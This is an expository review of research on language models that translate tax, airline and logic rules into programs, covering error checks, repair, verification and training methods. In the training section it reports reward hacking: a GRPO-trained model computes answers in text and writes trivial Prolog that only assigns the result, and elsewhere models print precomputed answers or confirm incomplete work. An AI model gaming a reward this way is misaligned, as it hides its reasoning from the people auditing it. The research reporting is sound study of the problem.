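A language that suits the problem in theory may still be a bad choice if models write it poorly. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested six models, including GPT-5, on calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic grid puzzles. Python did better than Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task, even though Z3 does the searching itself. The researchers attribute this to the larger amount of Python in training data. Answering directly beat writing programs in most combinations (15 in the abstract, 16 in the detailed results). Some of the Python programs were effectively direct answers, because DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked out a plan in its reasoning and wrote a program that only printed it.

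Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, compared text with Python, Z3 and a Python library for constraint problems on 66 tasks. Most models did best overall with text, but GPT-4o's best format depended on the task, with Python best for sorting words, Z3 for spotting formal fallacies, the constraint library for law school admission puzzles, and text for understanding humour.

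A study that tests only one formal language can find code either better or worse than text, depending on the language. In the September results of Beiser and colleagues, Ministral-8B's best score using text, with chain of thought, was 86.6%. Its best score was higher with NLTK, at 99.6%, but lower with Pyke, at 69.6%, and ASP, at 61.4%. Llama-8B's best scores followed the same pattern, at 68.8% with chain of thought, 93.2% with NLTK and 19.3% with ASP.

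The same doubt applies to the SARA tax cases, for which Jurayj and colleagues tested programs only in Prolog. GPT-5 did worse with programs than with direct answers, mainly because many of its programs gave no usable answer, so the gap may partly reflect how well it writes Prolog. More of the programs might have run in Python, but GPT-5 would have had to specify in the code how to treat each missing fact.

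## Catching errors by abstaining, comparing and repairing

A crash gives a warning, so a tax service can send the case to a human preparer instead of filing a wrong return. Direct answering rarely gives such a warning. In the SARA experiments by Jurayj and colleagues, all nine models returned an amount, right or wrong, in all 100 cases when they answered directly.

The warning requires no extra work, but it covers only some failures. When the models wrote whole programs, 34 of GPT-5's 47 failures were abstentions, but only 10 of o3's 25 were. The warning also becomes less useful as programs become more reliable. With exemplars and reference rules, most of GPT-4.1's few failures were programs that ran and returned a wrong amount.

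### Requiring two attempts to agree

To catch more errors, Jurayj and colleagues sampled two attempts from the same model and accepted an answer only if both gave the same amount. The attempts could be two direct answers, two programs or one of each. All other cases went to a tax professional.

This check misses mistakes that a model repeats. O3's direct answers agreed in 58 cases, and 17 of those answers were wrong. If errors were independent, the check would remove nearly all of them, because two unrelated mistakes in a tax calculation seldom lead to the same dollar amount. O3 solved 56 cases directly, so two independent attempts would agree on the right amount in only about 31 cases (0.56² = 0.31). The model evidently solves some cases every time and repeats the same misreading in others.

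The table shows how many of the accepted answers were wrong. "Facts-only" means that the model had exemplars and reference rules.

| | Direct twice | Whole program twice | Direct + whole program | Facts-only twice | Direct + facts-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13 of 55 | 5 of 31 | 6 of 33 | 5 of 86 | 0 of 47 |
| o3 | 17 of 58 | 9 of 74 | 10 of 62 | 8 of 82 | 5 of 56 |
| GPT-5 | 9 of 82 | 5 of 36 | 6 of 52 | 6 of 90 | 5 of 76 |
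| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 of 78 | 4 of 21 | 3 of 37 | 3 of 23 | 2 of 34 |

GPT-4.1 got 48 cases right and 52 wrong when it answered directly. When an answer was accepted only if a facts-only program gave the same amount, it got 47 right and none wrong, and deferred the other 53. With only 47 accepted answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The other three models had error rates of 6% to 9% with the same combination, so GPT-4.1's lack of errors may be partly luck.

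There is only weak evidence that two different methods share fewer misreadings than two attempts by the same method. For o3, combining a direct answer with a whole program gave a higher error rate than using two programs (16% versus 12%). For R1 the combination gave a lower error rate (8% versus 19%), but R1's figures come from very few answers. Both methods use the same model to read the same statute, so if the model misses an exception in one attempt, it may well miss it in the other.

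Shared errors are even more common on logic problems, where there are only a few possible answers. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 500 difficult logic problems three times. The model got about 77% right on average, but its three answers differed on only 7 problems. On more than 100 problems, all three answers were wrong in the same way, so voting could not have corrected them.

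### What a wrong return costs

Whether it is worth deferring half the cases to avoid a few errors depends on what the errors cost. Jurayj and colleagues estimated this for US taxpayers. Let y be the tax due, ŷ the system's figure and Δ = y − ŷ the amount by which the system understates the tax. Each case then has one of four costs:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| The figure is too high (Δ < 0) | −Δ, the amount overstated |
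| The figure is much too low (Δ greater than both $5,000 and 0.1y) | 0.2Δ |
| The system gives no answer | $270 |
| Any other outcome | $0 |

The first cost assumes that a taxpayer who overpays never gets the money back. The second is the 20% penalty in US law for a substantial understatement of income tax. The $270 is the Internal Revenue Service's estimate of what an average American spends on filing, which the researchers use as the price of a professional. Correct answers and small understatements cost nothing. The same penalty can apply to smaller understatements if the taxpayer was negligent, but the researchers assume that using an AI system doesn't count as negligence.

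Alice, the widow with six farm workers, owes $68,844, so an understatement becomes substantial above $6,884.40. If the system returns $60,000, it understates her tax by $8,844, and the cost is 0.2 × 8,844 = $1,768.80. An answer of $62,000 is within the limit and costs nothing, while an answer of $70,000 costs the full $1,156 that she overpays. Declining to answer costs $270. The formula penalizes overstatements much more heavily than understatements. Ann owes only $4,600, so even an answer of $0 would cost nothing in her case.

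The average over all cases is the break-even price, which a company would have to charge to cover the cost of its errors and the professionals' fees. The next table shows this price with the published 90% intervals.

| | Correct | Wrong | Deferred | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 ± 492.99 |
| GPT-4.1, direct + facts-only | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 ± 22.49 |
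| GPT-4.1, facts-only once | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 ± 341.76 |
| GPT-4.1, facts-only twice | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 ± 15.87 |
| GPT-5, facts-only once | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 ± 10.34 |
| GPT-5, facts-only twice | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 ± 13.84 |
| o3, direct twice | 41 | 17 | 42 | $3,472.29 ± 1,859.32 |
| o3, whole program once | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 ± 22.16 |
| o3, whole program twice | 65 | 9 | 26 | $77.51 ± 22.41 |

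The lowest price, $15.78, comes from a single facts-only run of GPT-5. The paper's text attributes this figure to a system that defers unless two samples agree, but its table gives $29.28 for that system. The extra $13.50 per case comes entirely from deferring five more cases. The second sample removed three wrong answers, but the formula had assigned them no cost, so removing them saved no money.

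A second facts-only sample helped GPT-4.1 far more. The eight wrong answers from a single run cost about $23,400 in total, and the five that remained after the check cost $228. A few large errors can dominate the total, so the interval for the single run is wider than the estimate. GPT-5's wrong answers also cost $228, with or without the second sample. The matching totals suggest that the two models made the same costly mistakes. If so, requiring the models to agree wouldn't catch those mistakes either.

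GPT-4.1's combination with no wrong answers costs $143.10, all of it for deferrals. Compared with two facts-only runs, it avoids $228 in error costs but sends 39 more cases to a professional, which costs $10,530. The stricter check would make sense only if errors were much more expensive than the formula assumes.

The break-even price can also make a nearly useless system look good. Llama 3.3 70B with R1's training answered only three cases with whole programs, two of them correctly. Its break-even price was $266.10, about half that of GPT-4.1's direct answers. The ordinary Llama model's break-even price for whole programs was about $252,000, so at least one of its 43 wrong answers must have cost more than half a million dollars. Rejecting any tax bill larger than the taxpayer's income would probably have caught that error.

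### Repairing programs with solver messages

When a program fails, a system can defer the case or, as Logic-LM did in 2023, return the error message to the model and ask for a corrected program. Suppose that Ann's program defines `dependant` but calls `dependent`. SWI-Prolog reports that the procedure `dependent` does not exist, and the model can use that message to fix the program. If the program instead leaves out the age limit, the engine returns 4200 with no error message, so the model has no information about what to fix.

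Ishay and Lee measured the effect of such repairs on their answer set programs. After each run, the model received the solver's output and either accepted the result or revised the program. Revision raised average accuracy across all their tests from 54.6% to 78.0%. The next table classifies the programs that were still wrong at the end, for four reasoning models on three sets of puzzles.

| | No revisions | With revisions |
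|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 360 | 18 |
| Ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Had no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Returned a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

Repair almost eliminated syntax errors, but slightly more programs then ran and returned a wrong solution. Some of these had probably failed to compile at first, which hid their misstated rules. Programs with no solution were also hard to repair, because the solver reports only that the rules conflict, not which ones.

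The loop ends when the model accepts a result, so it also depends on how well the model recognizes wrong ones. Of the results Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek-V3.

Error messages help more when faulty programs crash than when they run and return wrong answers. Vaccarino and colleagues tested repair that used only the solver's error messages. It raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points on constraint problems, where many programs crashed. It had almost no effect on logic and planning problems, because nearly all the wrong programs ran without errors.

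Asking a model to review its own program risks breaking a correct one. In the same study, the model looked for mistakes in one call, given only the problem and the program, and rewrote the program in a second call. Across four models and five test sets, this review broke 11.8% of the correct programs, and it broke more programs than it fixed. In a sample of logic problems, the review reported errors in 90.6% of the correct programs.

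### Checking what a program means

Catching an executable but wrong program requires some evidence about its meaning. One source is a model trained to score programs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SemOPT*, worked on optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest production plan that meets given conditions. On one test, three rounds of self-reflection corrected 66.7% of the programs that failed to run or had no solution, but only 21.4% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. The researchers therefore trained a small language model on pairs of working programs for the same problem, one right and one wrong. They made extra wrong programs by deliberately altering correct ones. If R⁺ and R⁻ are the scores for the right and wrong programs, training minimizes

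−ln σ(R⁺ − R⁻), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This quantity shrinks as the correct program's score rises above the other's. After training, the model scored a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen wrong one 74% to 83% of the time on three tests, up from 55% to 62% before training. Chance is 50%.

SemOPT accepts a program if its score is high. Otherwise, it searches for alternatives, revising the general approach first, then the equations and finally the code. On ComplexLP, a set of harder problems, accuracy with GPT-4.1 Nano rose from 41.4% to 82.9%. The same search reached 78.4% with an ordinary language model as judge, so most of the gain didn't depend on the trained scorer. A scorer for tax programs would need many cases with known answers. It could also learn from bad examples, because SemOPT's training data was initially sorted by whether each program gave the right answer,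 and a program with a wrong rule can still give the right answer.

Vaccarino and colleagues used fixed checks instead of a learned score. Their system, DRAGO, looks for three kinds of evidence that a program is faulty:

- The program breaks its own conventions, for example by giving a predicate the wrong number of arguments.
- Extra solver runs reveal a problem, such as premises that contradict each other.
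- The program doesn't match something that software can extract from the text, such as the number of objects mentioned.

A similar check could count the wage facts in Alice's program and compare the total with the six farm workers in the description. This would catch a program that has only five wage facts.

The language model still writes the repair, but DRAGO keeps it only if the new program runs and has fewer detected faults. A repair that changes the answer also needs independent support from another check. DRAGO broke only 1.3% of the correct programs, and its accuracy was on average 8.7 points higher than with self-review. In the sample of logic problems, its checks wrongly flagged 42.6% of correct programs, but the acceptance rule blocked 94.6% of the rewrites that would have made a correct answer wrong. DRAGO's main weakness is that a program that leaves out a condition can still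 run normally and pass every check, so DRAGO would probably miss a dropped exception in a statute.

#### Translating the program back into text

Another way to check meaning is to translate the formal version back into ordinary language. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. A model translates a rule into logic, describes the formula in English without seeing the original rule, and then translates that description back into logic. Z3 searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If it finds none, the two are equivalent.

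At first, the formulas matched for between 45% and 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the code. When they didn't match, a model compared the texts and formulas to find the first faulty step, and the system redid the work from there. After up to three repairs, Claude Opus 4.6's formulas matched for 85.3% of the traffic rules, compared with 64.7% when it started over each time.

For GPT-5.2, starting again worked slightly better than targeted repair (84.7% against 82.7%), because the model nearly always attributed errors to the first translation. Most of this tendency came from the instructions to examine the steps in order. When the researchers removed those instructions, the share of first diagnoses that attributed the error to the first translation fell from 84% to 9%. The match rate reached 90.7% when Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's errors.

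The two formulas can match even when both misstate the statute. Suppose the rule is that a child under 19 is a dependant unless married, and the first translation drops the exception. An accurate description of that formula will say only that a child under 19 is a dependant, and an accurate translation of the description will reproduce the faulty formula, so the check passes. The check tests whether the model can describe its formula and reconstruct it from the description, and it uses the original rule only when the two formulas disagree. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect an omission that appears in both formulas.

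The result still gives some information about faithfulness. In a separate test, the researchers had a small language model compare each original rule with the English description of its formula. The model judged the two unrelated or contradictory 1.5 to 2.5 times as often when the formulas still differed after repair as when they matched. Difficult rules may cause problems at every step, which would explain why failures in later steps often accompany one in the first. But the model also flagged about 16% of the rules that had passed. It wasn't trained on legal text, and some of its warnings were probably false.

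The missing exception would be easier to spot if the system compared the description with the statute. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) does this for airline rules written in Datalog, a relative of Prolog. A model that sees the code but not the original requirement describes what the code does, and the system compares that description with the requirement. The system also numbers the requirements so that it can check that each one has a rule. The comparison is still a judgment about two pieces of text and can be wrong. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a test on hand-labelled mathematical statements in which a round-trip check had an F1 score of 0.65 and a competing check had 0.85.

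*FOL-Proof* (2026) is designed to avoid relying on a model's judgment. It derives possible readings of a sentence through linguistic analysis, then certifies a formula only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. If the analysis is inconclusive, it abstains. The certificate is reliable only if every derived reading is legitimate. An October 2026 survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, still calls checking meaning an open challenge. Solvers can rigorously check a few properties, such as contradictions, while language models can assess the whole meaning but offer no guarantee.

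### Looking up the rules on demand

A model that overlooks a provision might do better if it can return to the statute as it works. Dou and colleagues tested a search arrangement, DAR, that allows this. They mainly used two harnesses, programs that run the model's commands and return the output. When the model signals that it has finished, Terminus-2 prompts it to confirm. Models tend to confirm even when the work is incomplete, so Terminus-KIRA adds stricter checks before they can submit an answer.

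The table shows accuracy in per cent on the hard cases from *DeonticBench*.

| | Tax, direct | Tax, Terminus-2 | Tax, KIRA | Airline, direct | Airline, Terminus-2 | Airline, KIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 51 | 60 | 3 | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53 | 29 | 77 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 | 11 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

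With KIRA, four of the six open models got worse at calculating tax, and all six got worse at airline costs. Dou and colleagues conclude that a harness helps strong models and hurts weaker ones, because the extra effort makes weaker models confident in a wrong answer. Qwen3.5-122B used about 401,000 tokens per attempt with Terminus-2, roughly four times as many as the strongest models. But the pattern has exceptions. Kimi K2 improved on tax despite having the lowest direct score on it, and Qwen3.5-397B had the highest tax score of any model with KIRA but solved no airline cases.

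The time limit explains some of the losses with KIRA, but not those with Terminus-2, where only 3% of the open models' attempts timed out. The losses were also mostly on calculations. On the yes/no tax questions, five of the six open models scored higher with KIRA than when answering directly, and the sixth scored the same.

More elaborate arrangements can hurt strong models too. In another experiment, a supervising model could divide a case among up to 50 calls to copies of itself. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 54.3% when answering directly to 11.4% with this setup on tax, and from 86.3% to 12.5% on airline costs.

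In RuleTrek, Yuan and colleagues tested finding rules separately from applying them. The models worked in a similar environment, with up to 200 steps and 30 minutes per problem. GPT-6.1-Sol, which scored 60.4% when given the rules, also had the best scores on the other two tests. It scored 62.5% on identifying the relevant rules and the links between them, and 55.3% on the full task of finding and applying them. The eleven models' average score on the full task fell from 76.5% on problems with at most three rules to 23.6% on those with 14 or more.

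The researchers traced each of GPT-6.1-Sol's failures on the full task to the first decisive error. In 54.9% of these failures, the model had found the relevant evidence but chosen the wrong rules. Supplying the correct rules raised its score by only about five points, so many of these problems would probably have gone wrong at a later step anyway.

In one game problem, a protective ward stops working after it first takes effect. GPT-6.1-Sol tracked this and solved the problem in 34 steps. Qwen3.8-Flash found the same rule but treated the ward as still active, and reached a wrong answer after 57 steps. Looking up the rule again doesn't help a model that has lost track of the facts.

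### Reporting the solver's answer

In many systems, the language model reports the program's result, so it can introduce an error even when the program is correct. Huang and Deng (2026) tested five open models on this step in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. They gave each model a small logic formula and the solver's verified verdict on whether all the formula's conditions could hold together. With neutral prompts, four models always reported the verdict correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Misleading text in the input made reversals far more common.

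Models can also disregard a solver's result because their own reasoning leads to a different answer. In a related test of the solver step, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 tried to work out the answer again and usually ran out of time. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examines the same conflict in mathematics. It sorts cases where a model's reasoning contradicts its code's output by whether the model accepts the reasoning or the output.

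Huang and Deng recommend taking the conclusion directly from the solver's output. For Ann, ordinary software would print the 4600 that Prolog returns, and the model could at most add an explanation. This guarantees that the program's result is reported accurately, but it removes the model as a check on the program. If Prolog returns 5000 because Ben's age is missing, a model given the case might flag the figure as wrong. A tax service could treat that flag as a failed agreement check and send the case to a professional, without letting the model replace the figure.

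## Training models to write programs and to choose when to write them

Abstention, agreement checks and repair deal with mistakes after a model has made them. Training could instead teach the model to write better programs, or to recognize when a program is worth writing.

### Three stages of training on rules

*DeonticBench* reports training runs on the open model Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers kept the hard cases for testing and trained the model on others in up to three stages.

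The first stage trains the model to imitate a reference program. The model receives the statutes and the case, and training raises the probability it assigns to each successive token of that program.

The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of programs for the same case. One is the reference program and the other comes from the untrained model. For each program, let g be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training, divided by its probability at the start of the stage. Training minimizes a loss like SemOPT's, with the same function σ:

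−ln σ(β(g⁺ − g⁻))

Here g⁺ corresponds to the reference program, g⁻ corresponds to the other program, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the reference program becomes more probable relative to the other.

In both stages the model learns from programs that something else wrote. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, it writes five programs of its own for each case, and SWI-Prolog runs them. Each program earns a reward R, and its advantage is R minus the average reward of the five. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The method is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The rewards are:

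- 1 if the program prints the correct answer
- between 0 and 0.2 if it stops with a syntax or runtime error, depending on how closely its predicates match those of the reference program
- 0 if it runs and gives a wrong answer, runs for more than 20 seconds, or is missing from the response

For a program that crashes, let S be its set of predicates, each identified by its name and number of arguments, and S* the set in the reference program. The reward is

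0.2 × |S ∩ S*| / |S ∪ S*|

The fraction is the number of predicates the two programs share, divided by the number that appear in either.

### How a crash can earn more than a wrong answer

Suppose that the reference program is the original one for Ann, which defines six predicates: `wages`, `child`, `age`, `dependant`, `taxable` and `tax`. The model writes two programs that differ from it only in the `dependant` rule. The first program has this line:

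```
dependant(P, C) :- child(P, C).
```

The second has the same line without its last bracket:

```
dependant(P, C) :- child(P, C.
```

Both programs leave out the age limit. The first runs, wrongly counts Cara as a dependant and returns 4200, so it scores 0. The second is also missing a bracket, so SWI-Prolog rejects the faulty line and then stops with an error because `dependant` has no definition. It still scores 0.2 because all six predicate names match the reference.

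How much this matters depends on the other programs in the group. If one of the five crashes with full overlap and the other four run but give wrong answers, the average reward is 0.04. The crashing program has an advantage of +0.16, so training makes it more likely. If one of those four is correct instead, the average rises to 0.24. The correct program then has an advantage of +0.76, and the crashing program has −0.04. Training now discourages the crashing program, but less than the three wrong ones, which have −0.24 each.

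The problem is therefore worst where the model almost never succeeds. If it gets 4% of its programs right, about 82% of groups of five programs contain no correct one (0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82).

*DeonticBench* describes the partial credit as a weak signal that encourages the model to use the right predicates. It has no training run without that credit, so it doesn't test whether the credit makes crashes more common. The scores show no obvious sign that it does. On yes/no tax questions without exemplars, adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised macro-F1 from 26.4 to 51.6, and a large increase in crashes would have lowered that score because a crash counts as a wrong answer.

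### What the training improved

The table shows scores on the hard cases. In the first four columns, the model wrote programs with examples in the prompt. The first two rows show accuracy in per cent, and the others show macro-F1.

| | Untrained | Imitation | Imitation + DPO | All three stages | All three stages, direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
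| Airline costs | 15.9 | 53.5 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 0.3 |
| Tax, yes/no | 29.1 | 41.6 | 43.1 | 54.0 | 59.2 |
| Immigration appeals | 10.3 | 35.0 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 54.2 |
| Housing law | 35.1 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 43.0 | 28.5 |

Scores improved most on airline costs, where imitation accounts for 38 of the 45 points gained. The later stages added less than the scores' uncertainty of about 10 points either way.

Without exemplars, airline accuracy was at most 0.3% at every stage, although the training pool contained 220 airline cases with reference programs. The model apparently became much better at following an airline program in the prompt but did not learn to write one on its own.

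Accuracy on tax amounts stayed below 10% in every setting. The highest score, 9.9%, came from direct answers after imitation alone. *DeonticBench* again attributes this to weak computation, but the training may also explain it. Only 65 numeric tax cases were left for training, compared with more than 5,200 housing questions. Reinforcement learning also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. The reference programs for those 65 cases average about 790 tokens, but those for the hard cases average 1,236, so a program as long as a typical hard case needs could never earn a reward. Although the test allows an error of one dollar, the reward as described requires an exact match, so a correct program that printed Alice's tax to the cent might have received no reward.

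### Rewarding the answer or the program

With easier problems and a much smaller model, reinforcement learning has made a far larger difference. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained two copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the same 1,750 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, one by imitation and the other by GRPO. On the first try, the imitation-trained model solved 21.6% of the validation problems and the GRPO-trained model solved 85.3%. When the models had up to 20 tries and stopped at the first program that returned a number, they solved 65.1% and 89.9%.

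However, the more accurate model had mostly stopped using Prolog to reason. In one problem, Louise has to bake 60 cakes over several days. The model worked out in text that 10 remained, then wrote a program whose only rule was `solve(C) :- C = 10.` This is the same shortcut as writing `tax(ann, 4600).` for Ann. Mellgren and colleagues counted a program as properly structured if it contained at least one arithmetic constraint and one predicate besides `solve`. On the first try, 64.3% of programs from the model trained by imitation were properly structured, compared with 1.1% from the model trained with GRPO.

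Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the main reward checks the answer but not where the reasoning took place. They also tried a reward that gives credit for predicates and constraints and cuts that credit by 80% if the program just assigns a number to the answer. From their results they infer a trade-off between accuracy and auditability (how well a reader can check the reasoning in the program).

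Their figures suggest the trade-off between accuracy and structure can be small. With a prompt that asked the model to review its reasoning before writing code, the simpler reward gave 88.5% accuracy and 1.3% structured programs over multiple tries, while the reward for structure gave 87.7% and 91.5%. But with another prompt, switching to the reward for structure lowered first-try accuracy from 85.3% to 64.3%. The structure test is also easy to pass, since a model could still work out the answer in text and then write a program to fit it.

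Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Code*, also trained models on GSM8K with a Prolog interpreter. The next table compares the rewards for correctness in the three studies.

| | Correct | Runs, wrong answer | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeonticBench* | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Mellgren and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 0.5 or less |
| Pennino and colleagues | 1 | −1 | −0.5 for a syntax error, −0.1 for a timeout |

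Mellgren and colleagues give a wrong number a higher reward than a failed program, while the other two studies can give the failed program the higher reward. Rewarding the failed program more makes some sense for a tax service that defers cases when the program crashes. But training on such a reward may teach a model to write broken code on difficult cases, when it would be better to say that it is unsure.

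In the study by Pennino and colleagues, ordinary GRPO made a 7-billion-parameter coding model worse when its prompt contained an exemplar. The share of problems on which at least one of the model's four attempts was right fell from 81.4% before training to 67.2% after 1,500 steps. The model's responses had become shorter, and Pennino and colleagues blame a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. When they added a reward for reasoning of between 90 and 130 tokens, the figure was 85.6%, and when they also removed the penalty, it was 89.3%. Both runs kept the reward that ranks a crash above a wrong answer, so that ranking alone can't explain the decline.

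The improvement carried over to altered problems with two extra clauses, where success without an exemplar rose from 29.8% to 67.3%. These figures overstate how useful the model would be in practice, because a problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct, and a user wouldn't know which attempt to trust.

### Deciding between code and text

After all three stages of training, Qwen2.5-32B did better with programs on airline and housing questions and better with direct answers on the other three sets. A system that picked the better method for each kind of question would beat one that always used the same method.

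In 2024, models were poor at choosing when to write a program. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, tested six models on 14 tasks that code can solve. When GPT-4o had to use code, it got 100% of multiplication problems right, compared with 38% in text. On questions about dates, it scored 64% with code and 88% in text. When each score was taken as a percentage of the best score on that task, code averaged 80.3 and text 79.9 across all 14 tasks.

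When GPT-4o could choose, it multiplied small numbers in text and large ones with code. It made its mistakes on medium-sized numbers, where it still used text when it should have used code. Telling it to use code didn't always help. In Game 24, where the player combines given numbers to make 24, GPT-4o scored 23% in text but 5% when told to use code, because its programs often tested an expression it had guessed instead of searching for one. A different prompt, from the agent framework AutoGen, raised the score to 88%.

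Chen and colleagues got the best average result by asking for both a text answer and a code answer, then having the model combine them. This scored 79.5 across the six models, compared with 77.2 for always using code. Asking a model to rate its confidence in each method and use the higher-rated one scored 69.4.

Later, *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate model to choose, using a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters to guide GPT-4o. In each round, the Llama model prompts GPT-4o to use code or text, then either accepts the answer or sends new instructions. It also receives a script's rating of how much real computation the code contains and the result of a second check, in which GPT-4o writes code to verify its answer.

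The guide first learned to imitate 12,000 successful sequences of advice, then trained with DPO on 5,500 preference pairs. For the pairs, a correct final answer in round i scored 15 − i and a wrong one scored −i. Each earlier piece of advice received the average score of what followed it. Because a wrong answer scores −2 in round 2 but −5 in round 5, the guide could learn to give up early. The DPO data therefore included only pairs in which at least one option had a positive score.

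On 37 tasks, using the same kind of averaged score, GPT-4o scored 52.1 with text, 69.6 with code and 86.4 with CodeSteer. OpenAI's o1 scored 82.7 with text. When a similar Llama model chose between code and text only once, at the start, GPT-4o scored 77.9. Chen and colleagues credit CodeSteer's higher score to its guidance over several rounds. But without DPO, a form of preference training, the score with CodeSteer was only 79.1, so most of its lead over the single choice seems to come from that training. On nine tasks that the guide had not trained on, GPT-4o scored 81.3 with CodeSteer and 72.1 with the single choice, so the skill carried over to new tasks of a similar kind.

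A model can also learn to choose when to write a program. Chen and Liu (2025), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to call a code interpreter as often as it needed while reasoning. They used imitation, then reinforcement learning in stages, with the training samples grouped by how much the model stood to improve on them. Average accuracy on 37 test tasks rose from 44.1% to 72.4%, slightly above GPT-4o with its own code interpreter (70.9%). *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) also describes imitation followed by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the correct solution.

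### Alternating text and code without training

In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) left the model unchanged and used examples to show it how to mix the two methods. In their system, CodeAdapt, the model can write text, Python or both in each turn. Software runs any code and returns the output, and later turns can use the earlier results. The model has up to ten turns, 16,000 output tokens and four minutes per problem.

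The exemplars come from the model's own work on five practice problems per task. The model attempts each problem six times and can retry after an imperfect answer. The system keeps the three best attempts for each problem and tries each one as an exemplar on the other four problems. It then puts the two that help most, taken from different problems, into the prompt. For each task, this takes 30 first attempts and 60 trials (5 × 3 × 4). Preparing one model for all eight tasks cost less than $25.

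Zhang and colleagues compared each of four ordinary models with a related reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. The table shows averages over the four pairs. All figures are percentages except those for creativity, which measure how different the chosen words are from one another.

| | Ordinary model, text | Text and code, no exemplars | CodeAdapt | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
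| IFBench (following instructions) | 35.2 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Collie (writing under constraints) | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| MuSR (reading comprehension) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Creativity | 76.1 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Correcting typos | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzle) | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
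| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

CodeAdapt beat the reasoning models on six tasks, tied on Zebra and lost badly on AIME. With CodeAdapt, three of the four ordinary models did better overall than their reasoning counterparts. The exception was Qwen3 30B, which scored 59.6%, while its reasoning version scored 63.8%.

Access to code alone lowered scores on four of the eight tasks. Exemplars alone helped less than CodeAdapt did. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 44.7 across the tasks when answering in text, 50.1 in text with exemplars chosen as they were for CodeAdapt, and 70.1 with CodeAdapt. The choice of exemplars could also make a large difference. On Countdown, V3 scored 14.7% when Zhang and colleagues chose exemplars only for being correct, and 71.6% when they chose those that helped with other problems.

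The comparison favours CodeAdapt in one respect, because the reasoning models answered in text without exemplars or an interpreter. It shows that an ordinary model with these aids can match a reasoning model without them, but it doesn't show which model would do better if both had them.

The prompts didn't require code, and the share of reasoning written in code varied with the task. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was about 80% on Zebra puzzles, 20% on AIME and 10% on the creativity task.

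Four of the eight tasks supply explicit rules or constraints in the prompt. IFBench and Collie restrict the wording of a text, for example by fixing the last word of each sentence. Countdown requires the model to reach a target using each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and a Zebra puzzle gives clues that together determine the answer. None of the four involves applying a statute to a person's circumstances. The nearest equivalent for tax law is the search arrangement DAR, which had mixed results.

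In the four tasks, a short program can test a proposed answer against the rules, for instance by checking the last word of each sentence or evaluating an arithmetic expression. The model can then revise its answer until it passes. But to test whether Ann owes $4,600, a program has to calculate her tax from the whole tax code, and a model that has misread the age limit will probably repeat the mistake in the test.
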